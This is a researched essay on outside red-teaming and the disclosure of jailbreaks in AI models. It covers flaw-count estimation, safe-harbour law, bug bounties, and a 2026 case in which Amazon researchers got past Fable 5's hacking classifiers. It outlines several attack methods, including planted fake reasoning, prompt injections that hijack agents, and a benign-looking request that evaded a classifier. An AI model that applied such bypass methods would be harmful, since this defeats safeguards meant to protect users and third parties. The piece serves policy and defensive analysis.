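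It weakens the argument from variety less, because Gray Swan and its partners had written the scenarios and GPT-Red only had to solve them. OpenAI had earlier observed that automated attackers tend to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that one of GPT-Red's early discoveries, a way of planting fake reasoning for the target model to follow, fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Contestants on the Arena had used what looks like the same idea in spring 2025, and by the end of that year it was their most successful strategy.

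Some researchers have also worked on both sides. Eric Wallace, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr helped extract ChatGPT's training data from outside OpenAI in 2023, and all three later worked on GPT-Red at the company.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

When two teams search separately for vulnerabilities, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

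Suppose a developer's team finds 40 flaws, outsiders find 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The internal team had already found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the internal team has found about 40% of the total, so the total is about 100. In general, for lists of length *N* and *K* with *L* flaws in common,

estimated total = *N* × *K* / *L*

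and here 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, which leaves about 42. If they had 20 flaws in common, the estimate would be 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, with 50 found and 10 left.

The overlap also shows how many flaws the outsiders add to the developer's list, which is 18 in the first case and 10 in the second. But with lists this short, the estimated total is imprecise. If chance had made the overlap 9 or 15 instead of 12, the estimate would have been 133 or 80.

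A more serious problem is that the formula assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are easier than others, both teams tend to find the same easy ones, and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 200 flaws, 40 easy and 160 hard. The internal team finds 30 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and the outsiders find 24 easy flaws and 6 hard ones. If they search independently, they will share about 18 of the easy flaws (three quarters of the outsiders' 24) and probably none of the hard ones. The formula then gives a total of 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67. The teams have found 52 different flaws and believe that about 15 are left, when the true number is 148.

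Nasr and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied training-data leaks. A model repeats some memorised passages far more readily than others, so they rejected the fish-counting formula and used a method that allows for this. For one open model with 6 billion weights, that method still predicted only about 3.6 million distinct memorised passages from a first sample. The researchers found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text.

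They also found an overlap between what people could extract from that model with and without its training data. For a sample of passages from the data, they compared the results of someone who had the data and prompted the model with each passage's true opening to those of someone who didn't have the data.

| Passages recovered | Number |
|---|---|
| Both with and without the training data | 1,799 |
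| Only with the training data | 3,211 |
| Only without the training data | 618 |

The search with the data found 5,010 passages, about twice the 2,417 found without it. But it missed a quarter of the passages the other search found, probably in part because it counted only the model's single most likely continuation. Inside information was a large advantage here, but an outsider could still add to the findings.

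The error can also go the other way. If the internal team works with gradients and the outsiders with role-play, they may find different flaws, and the small overlap will make the estimated total too large. The developer would then overestimate how many flaws remain, but would be right to conclude that it needs both kinds of search.

### What counts as one jailbreak

The formula also requires a list of separate flaws, which is hard to draw up for jailbreaks. The late-2025 competition's count of 8,648 successes excludes only repeats of the same text on the same model for the same task, so a successful attack that differs by one word is counted again. One family contained 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It could count as one flaw, 63 flaws, or nine, one for each model.

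Dziemian and colleagues grouped all the attempts into 27 strategies. The number of things to fix is presumably somewhere between 27 and 8,648, but there is no natural rule for determining it. Anthropic had the same difficulty with only four winners. It classified one winner's jailbreak as universal, another's as borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of an answer and adapt the method to several questions, and the other two as not universal.

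Chance makes matching even harder. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. If an attack works half the time, two teams could both try it and only one of them would list it. The set of flaws also changes, because each new version of a model removes some and may add others.

### Objections to relying on outsiders

Outside testers look for the flaws that bring prizes and attention. Anthropic paid them to extract answers about chemical weapons, and Gray Swan's latest sponsors are paying them to hijack agents. Longpre and Appel cite bad mental-health advice as an example of the harm AI systems already do, but prizes for jailbreaks do little to uncover it. Organisers can direct testers' effort, however. In late 2025 Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models attracted between 130 and 160 people. Longpre and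 colleagues want developers' reward schemes to cover more than security flaws. Internal teams have a similar problem, because they search where their managers tell them to.

Sorting the reports can also take up a lot of a developer's time. Contestants in the same competition submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, with nearly seven failures for every success, and only automated judges made the number manageable. Many reports describe the same flaw in different words. Longpre and Appel propose a standard form for reporting how to reproduce a flaw and how often it occurs, which should make duplicates easier to spot. Duplicates are also informative. In early August 2023, weeks before OpenAI received a report, several other people independently came across the behaviour that Nasr and colleagues were exploiting, though these people didn't realise that it exposed training data. If good-faith testers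 keep finding the same flaw within a month of each other, an attacker probably can too, and the developer should fix it first.

One objection to outside testing is that it usually starts after release, when attackers are already at work. Developers can address this by inviting testers earlier. Anthropic held its public challenge before it put the classifiers into its products, and the spring 2025 competition included several unreleased models. Uninvited testers must still wait for release, but their work protects later users, and developers can use the findings in the next model.

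Publishing a flaw can help attackers. With ordinary software, researchers usually wait for the repair before publishing, but a repair to a model is often partial, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models in the competition. According to Longpre and Appel, researchers who find such a flaw often tell only one developer or nobody. They want a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company and set a publication date. Until one exists, researchers can publish their findings without the details needed to carry out the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues described their most general attacks only in outline. They released 95 working attacks, all against an open model called Qwen, after checking that none worked on closed models. Withholding details prevents other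 researchers from reproducing the results and fully checking them.

The last objection is that developers may use the crowd as cheap labour and do less testing themselves. The $55,000 Anthropic paid out for its public challenge works out to about $15 per hour of participants' time, and all of it went to the four winners. Forbes describes a security engineer who earned $10,000 on the Arena from more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year, or less than $10 a challenge. He says he began for fun, and other participants may find the practice or reputation reward enough. Gray Swan uses what participants produce to train the security products it sells.

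GPT-Red suggests that at least one developer with easy access to outside testers has put more effort into its own search. Other developers may not, and an outsider can't see how hard an internal team is trying. Comparing outside reports with the team's own findings offers a partial check. If outsiders with free accounts keep reporting easy flaws that the team hadn't found, the team isn't searching enough. This works only if the developer records its findings before the outside reports arrive and lets somebody else compare the two lists.

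## The terms on which outsiders may search and report

An outsider who attacks a chatbot without permission is usually breaking a contract, because developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards. The developer can sue her, or quickly close her account without going to court, even if she always meant to report what she found. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers fear losing their accounts, which has happened at many companies, and that some may also fear hurting their chances of getting a job there. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accuse AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

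An account ban probably hurts a good-faith tester more than an attacker, who can open another account under a false name. A researcher who publishes under her own name can't easily do that, and without an account she can't reproduce her finding or check whether a fix worked.

### Anti-hacking law and copyright

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and companies can also sue under it. In 2022 the Justice Department announced it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the act. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

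The doubt comes from the word "security". Getting an assistant to leak a stranger's emails exposes a security flaw by almost anyone's definition, but showing that a chatbot discriminates against women or produces sexual images of real people may not. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that existing protections may not cover testers who find these other problems. The Justice Department's policy also applies only to criminal charges, so it wouldn't stop a company from suing.

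Software is a copyrighted work, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to such works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. AI researchers petitioned for one in the 2024 round, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered generative AI research as a class of its own. The Register recommended against an exemption, and the Library of Congress (2024) followed her advice in the rules that took effect on 28 October that year.

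Levy reports in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* that the Register of Copyrights thought the researchers' problems came from the platforms' control over their own services, so "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns". She had a point, because an exemption would have protected a tester from a claim under section 1201 but wouldn't have required any company to keep the tester's account open.

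When it refused the exemption, the Copyright Office also said that several common testing methods don't violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, getting around rate limits, and opening a new account after a ban. If a company threatens a tester under section 1201 for using one of these methods, she can cite the Office's reading of the law. But that reading isn't an exemption, and it doesn't protect her from claims under her contract or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that section 1201 probably still forbids researchers from breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security.

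The U.S. Copyright Office has begun a new round, and its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* says the Register intends to renew all but one of the existing exemptions by a streamlined procedure. AI research has no exemption to renew, so its supporters would have to win a new one with fresh evidence. On 28 October 2026 the Office sorted the requests that need a full hearing into ten classes, with comments due between 7 December 2026 and 22 March 2027. The Office doesn't say in its overview whether any of the ten covers AI research. The resulting exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

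### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from legal action and account bans. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large, general-purpose models that others build products on) offered outside testers comprehensive protection.

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard promise for AI research that any company on its platform can adopt. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and to provoke unintended outputs, which the platform's older promise for security research didn't clearly cover. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue good-faith testers and to support them if someone else does. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* argues that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith and shouldn't withdraw its protection after a disagreement.

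New programmes on HackerOne get the older safe harbour automatically, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI research. Opting in doesn't widen the list of products that outsiders may test. That safe harbour also can't bind other companies, which matters when a tester attacks a product built on another company's model. HackerOne defines a safe harbour as protection from legal action, which leaves out much of what AI testers worry about.

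GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to sue participants in its bounty programme or report them to the police for accidental or good-faith violations. It also grants them a limited exemption from its own site policies. It passes details of a report to another affected company only after that company commits not to take legal action against the tester.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI selects members of its red-team network through applications and decides which of them to use, some for only five to ten hours a year. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, testing counts as good-faith only if its sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, and testers are to do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists.

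That last rule is harder to apply to a model than to conventional software, where one demonstration is usually enough. A tester who wants to show that an attack on a model works half the time has to repeat it, and she may wonder whether ten successful attacks are more than the minimum.

### Which companies accept reports

Piao and colleagues surveyed 264 AI vendors and found that the terms are uneven across the industry. They took the vendors from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and collected every published policy or contact address for reporting flaws, 168 in all. They also tracked changes, up to August 2025, in the policies that mention AI.

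They sorted the vendors into three groups:

| Vendor's approach to AI vulnerabilities | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions them and offers some way to report them | 46 | 17% |
| Accepts reports of flaws but doesn't say how it treats AI ones | 115 | 44% |
| Refuses reports about AI or has no reporting channel | 103 | 39% |

Nearly all of the last group, 96 vendors, have no channel. Such vendors make up 8% of model providers but 68% of data-science and machine-learning platforms, whose products may be harder for outsiders to reach.

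Safe harbours are less common than reporting channels. Roughly 54 vendors, or one in five of the sample, offer a safe harbour. About two thirds of the policies that mention AI contain one, compared with 18% of the rest. Vendors that mention AI are also about twice as likely to commit to a response time, though these commitments range from a fixed 90 days to "as soon as possible".

Companies accept reports most readily when their own property or their customers' data is at stake. Of the ten policies that mention model extraction, which means stealing a model through its outputs, nine accept reports of it. Only ten of the 22 that mention harmful or insecure output accept reports of it, and only one of the seven that mention false statements does. Yet discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors.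 The incident database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overrepresents harms that journalists can see and underrepresents break-ins that attract little notice.

The study measures what companies publish, and a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI problems may still accept a good report of one. Some of the findings are out of date. In 2025 OpenAI was one of eight vendors that directed reports of AI problems to a separate channel that paid no reward, but it has since begun paying for some of these reports.

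### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. It accepts reports of some problems that don't count as security flaws, and runs alongside two other programmes with quite different terms.

| OpenAI programme | What it rewards | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Bug Bounty | Flaws in software and infrastructure | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
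| Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and certain other AI risks | $7,500 | The public |
| Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological questions | $50,000 | Vetted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |

The Safety Bug Bounty covers indirect prompt injections that make a user's agent do something harmful or leak private information, outputs that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account restrictions. General jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's example is one that only makes the model use rude language or repeat facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and that it can fix with a specific step. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with a recommended remedy, and OpenAI decides the amount.

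OpenAI requires reported agent hijacks to work at least 50% of the time. This saves its staff from chasing failures they can't reproduce, but it excludes many dangerous attacks. A malicious email that works 10% of the time falls well below the threshold, yet if an attacker sent it to 1,000 people whose agents read it, it would hijack about 100 of those agents.

The threshold is also hard to apply because OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many times to try each attack. If the company tried each attack ten times and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would fail about 17% of the time.

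OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks privately. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, kept the top reward at $25,000 but cut the number of questions to five. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. After 27 July, only GPT-5.6 would be in scope.

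Whether $50,000 is generous depends on how long the search takes. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge spent about 3,700 hours and found one universal jailbreak. At that rate, the new reward would pay about $13.50 an hour and the old one less than $7.

The agreements for the first two rounds covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, and testers in the permanent programme also have to sign one. A tester bound by such terms can't tell the public whether she succeeded or how hard she tried, so outsiders learn only what OpenAI chooses to publish.

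The much larger rewards that OpenAI announced in November 2026 are for security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, while exceptional ones can still earn up to $100,000. That higher limit dates from an earlier increase, when OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* raised it from $20,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains the bonuses, which multiply the base by 1.30 for a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. A further 1.15 for the most loyal participants gives

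$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out that the $172,000 is OpenAI's own example of the maximum reward and that nobody had received that much. In another example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

Until November, reporting a flaw that let an attacker take over someone's account paid about the same as reporting one that let an attacker hijack someone's agent. Since the increase, the account flaw can pay almost seven times as much, although a hijacked agent with access to a mailbox may do its owner just as much damage. A tester who can find both therefore has a good financial reason to concentrate on conventional software.

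### From find to publication

In coordinated disclosure, a tester reports a vulnerability privately to those who can fix it and publishes it only after an agreed time. The procedure comes from conventional software, where it works fairly smoothly. Suppose a tester finds that she can open another customer's conversations by changing a number in a web address. She confirms it with two accounts of her own, writes down the steps and sends them to the company. Its staff repeat the steps, decide how serious the flaw is and fix the code. She checks that the steps no longer work, and then both sides publish.

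If a flaw in OpenAI's software qualifies for an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, OpenAI gives the tester the entry's CVE number before the entry is public. When the flaw becomes public, OpenAI lists it on a disclosure page and credits the tester if she wants.

Now suppose she has found a jailbreak that works half the time on this company's chatbot and also works on models from two competitors. She may have trouble even submitting a report, because many companies don't accept them for jailbreaks.

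If the company accepts the tester's report, it retrains the model, and the attack's success rate falls from 50% to 5%. An attacker who needed five attempts for a 95% chance of success now needs 59. This is a real improvement, but the attack still works, and the company has no version of the model that it could honestly call fixed. Publishing the prompt would give attackers something they can use, but if the tester waits for a complete repair, she may never publish.

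She also has to think about the two competitors. If each of the three companies has an 80% chance of reducing the risk within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all three do so is only 51%, so any single publication date will often be too early for at least one of them. She may not be free to warn the competitors either. Under Anthropic's policy, testers must notify the company before disclosing a vulnerability, or even its existence, to a third party, which includes other developers. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements for the 2025 and April 2026 biology programmes are stricter, since they cover every prompt and finding.

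No common office would take one report for all three, so she has to find each company's form. She also can't know which other businesses have built products on the affected models. Piao and colleagues recall a team that found a weakness in several companies' commercial language systems that an attacker could exploit with a single invisible character in the input. The team got little response, and most of the providers didn't fix the problem at the time.

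### Three remedies

Longpre and his 33 co-authors propose a remedy for each of these difficulties. The first remedy is a standard flaw report, together with agreed rules of engagement for testers. With a standard report, the tester in the example could write up her jailbreak once and send it to all three companies. If the report also gave the exact version of the model and its settings, a company could repeat the test under the same conditions and compare success rates before and after a fix.

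The second remedy is for developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour. HackerOne's promise for AI research partly tries to put this into practice. HackerOne lists the paper, which Cohen co-wrote, among the recommendations it followed. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty also moves in this direction by accepting problems that aren't security flaws, though it still excludes most jailbreaks. Both measures are voluntary, and a company that doesn't want to hear about its flaws needn't adopt either.

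One of the three proposals is common infrastructure that would pass reports of flaws shared by several companies to everyone affected. This seems the most useful of the three for jailbreaks that transfer between models, and the hardest to set up. A central office would hold working attacks on unrepaired models, so it would be an obvious target for thieves. Its legal position could also be uncertain. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in its account of the 2024 ruling that American law broadly protected companies that shared information for cybersecurity, but that protection for sharing other kinds of AI flaws was less clear.

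### Why developers keep the limits

Developers' most serious reason for these limits is that attackers can pose as researchers. Someone trying to make a weapon and someone testing the safeguards may type the same prompt. If a developer promised never to ban good-faith testers, any attacker it caught could claim to be one.

Reporting a vulnerability quickly is some evidence of good faith, but an attacker who thinks the company has noticed him can do that too. Vetting testers beforehand is safer, and it seems justified for tests involving biological weapons. But it keeps out people whom a company wouldn't think to invite, and Longpre complains that selective access programmes leave some groups of researchers underrepresented. Developers have much less reason to require vetting for attacks that endanger only the tester's own account, or a second account she has set up as the victim.

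Attackers can also reuse published attacks. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI's biology programmes are more restrictive, and their announcements of July 2025 and July 2026 give no date after which testers may speak. Keeping dangerous prompts secret is sensible, but the danger doesn't explain why testers should also keep quiet about how many people tried, for how long, and how many succeeded. Anthropic published such figures after its own challenge without describing the attacks in enough detail for others to use them.

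Developers also have more practical reasons for excluding some AI reports. Of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, eight do so because the reporter can't show enough impact, and seven because the supposed attack is expected model behavior. Google says that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". A company that pays for every variation on a problem it can't eliminate could spend its whole budget without making the product much safer.

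Poor reports are also a growing problem. In January 2026 the open-source project curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bounty after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI, according to Clubic. OpenAI's 15% bonus for high-quality reports is a milder response to the same kind of problem, although the company doesn't describe it that way. Requiring evidence that an attack works repeatedly also keeps out bad reports. But instead of insisting on a 50% success rate, a developer could ask testers how many times they tried an attack and how often it worked, then judge attacks that succeed less often by how many people they could harm.

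## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was took a leading AI model offline for almost three weeks. The model came in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic released it only to vetted organisations, which use it for defence under Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights but more safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request for help with hacking, they pass the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of letting Fable 5 answer.

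### Testing before release

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before release. None found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls breaking these safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

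According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently didn't count this jailbreak as universal.

As with Anthropic's earlier classifiers, a long search that finds no universal jailbreak doesn't rule one out, and many more people can search after release. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. If one in 100,000 of the first 100 million spent an hour attacking it, they would add another 1,000 hours of testing, though most would be less skilled.

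### What Amazon found, and with what access

Fable 5 came out on Tuesday, 9 June, and researchers at Amazon soon found a way past its safeguards. Amazon counts as an outside tester, but it had unusually close ties to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first 12 partners in Project Glasswing.

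The best evidence of what access the researchers had comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who reviewed their report at Anthropic's request. She writes that they gave the same requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (quoted in Willison, 2026). They could therefore query a restricted model as well as the public one, and compare the responses to see what Fable 5's safeguards were blocking. Everything Moussouris describes needs only black-box access, and any customer could have done the part that involved Fable 5.

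The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused one request but complied with another that looked like ordinary programming work, and the researchers then carried out further steps by hand. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5* reports that they found flaws in at least four programs. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours Amazon spent or how often the technique worked.

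Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was discussing the finding with officials on 11 June, two days after the release. If the researchers started on release day, they took at most two days to find something that thousands of hours of earlier testing had apparently missed. Or the earlier testers may have seen the behaviour and thought it too minor to report. This one flaw isn't enough to judge their work, because they may have found many others that Anthropic fixed before release. But it shows that testing by several parties, inside and outside the company, can leave a flaw that another outsider finds quickly with ordinary requests.

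### How the report reached the government

Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On 11 June Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

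Other accounts suggest the government played a more deliberate role. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 for that reason or on its own initiative. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios doesn't say whether they had found anything themselves.

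Telling the developer first was in keeping with coordinated disclosure, but the government then learned of the flaw before Anthropic had fixed it.

The government's and Anthropic's accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

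At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. The order barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without permission, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### Why the government acted

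Most of the government's reasons come from unnamed officials. One told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, Mythos's abilities make any way around Fable 5's safeguards more dangerous than a similar flaw in a weaker model. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and said the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated.

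Semafor reported, again from unnamed sources, that the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic when Amazon's report arrived. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes unless autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance were excluded. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had also learned Anthropic was giving Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications firm suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. The public evidence doesn't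 show how much the jailbreak mattered, but a company with better government relations might have been given more time to fix it.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic argues mainly that an attacker would have gained almost nothing. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

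If these tests are right, the outputs in Amazon's report weren't dangerous, but the technique might still have been. Amazon tested it on known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find. On harder code, the technique might have gotten Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss. A tester could check by using it on such flaws and counting how many Fable 5 finds. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe a test of this kind.

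Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been any bypass. She argued that defenders need a model to find and repair flaws, so Fable 5 had worked as intended. But a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, points out that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses. Moussouris's view also doesn't explain why Fable 5 refused the first request. Anthropic says that its classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests to be safe, and that the technique got the model to do something they normally block. That makes the technique a vulnerability under the definition used here, though perhaps a trivial one.

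Moussouris says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison quotes. But Anthropic chose her, and Techzine reports that she says she was the only outside expert to read Amazon's report. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to withdraw the controls. The signatories argue that Mythos-class models are very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that several other models can review code in a similar way. The letter is useful evidence about what other tools can do, but if Moussouris was the only outside reader of Amazon's report, the other signatories hadn't checked its results.

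The export order itself also drew objections. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the authorities it relied on weren't designed for models that people use only through an API. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that such orders could make developers less open with the government. If so, the harm to future testing could outlast the suspension, because a developer that fears losing its product over a minor finding has a reason to let fewer people test it.

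### The repair and its cost

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after more than two weeks of talks, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked with officials to train a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

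The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but even a small increase can affect a lot of people. Suppose 100 out of every million programming requests use the technique, and the classifier blocks 99 of them along with an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests. It would then block about 5,000 more harmless requests in order to stop those 99.

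Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The first claim seems too pessimistic if Anthropic's 99% figure is right, but the company's account partly supports the second. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, a claim Anthropic doesn't make.

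It is also unclear how much the repair protects anyone. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws. The new classifier therefore matters mainly if the technique would have worked on harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 can't.

Anthropic now says that Fable 5.1, the next version, will allow vulnerability discovery. Some of what Amazon got Fable 5 to do may therefore no longer count as a vulnerability, because Anthropic no longer means to prevent it.

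### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor determines a jailbreak's level by scoring it on four axes and adding up the scores.

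| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | The technique works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public or very easy to find |

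Capability gain matters most, because the assessor rates a jailbreak that scores zero on it CJS-0 without scoring the other three axes. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor can raise the level, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix it soon.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used piece of logging software. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and dangerous, so it would score well above zero. If somebody jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated only CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects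 Log4Shell.

This makes sense as a measure of what an attacker gains, but it means a rating can go out of date. A jailbreak can become less serious because rival developers have released more capable models, even if its output is as harmful as before. If several companies' models can help with an attack, each company can truthfully say that an attacker gains little by jailbreaking its own model.

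The rating of Amazon's finding depends first on capability gain. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, the finding is CJS-0, however simple and widely known the technique is. If the technique could also reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, it scores on capability gain and the other axes count too. Its discoverability score would then be high, since news reports have described the technique. With the scale, Anthropic and the government would have known what to measure in June, but they would still have needed someone to measure it.

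### Who does the grading

When Amazon's report arrived, Anthropic called the flaw minor, the government called it a national security threat, and Moussouris said there was no flaw. They had not agreed on a procedure for settling the disagreement or on an arbiter.

The draft scale doesn't provide such a judge. Its rule against lowering a score prevents a developer from explaining away an inconvenient total, but the developer can still influence the total by choosing which other models to compare its own with, how hard to push them and how difficult to make the test cases. A jailbreak can also score lower on the discoverability axis when its finder keeps quiet, so a developer could improve its own ratings by requiring secrecy.

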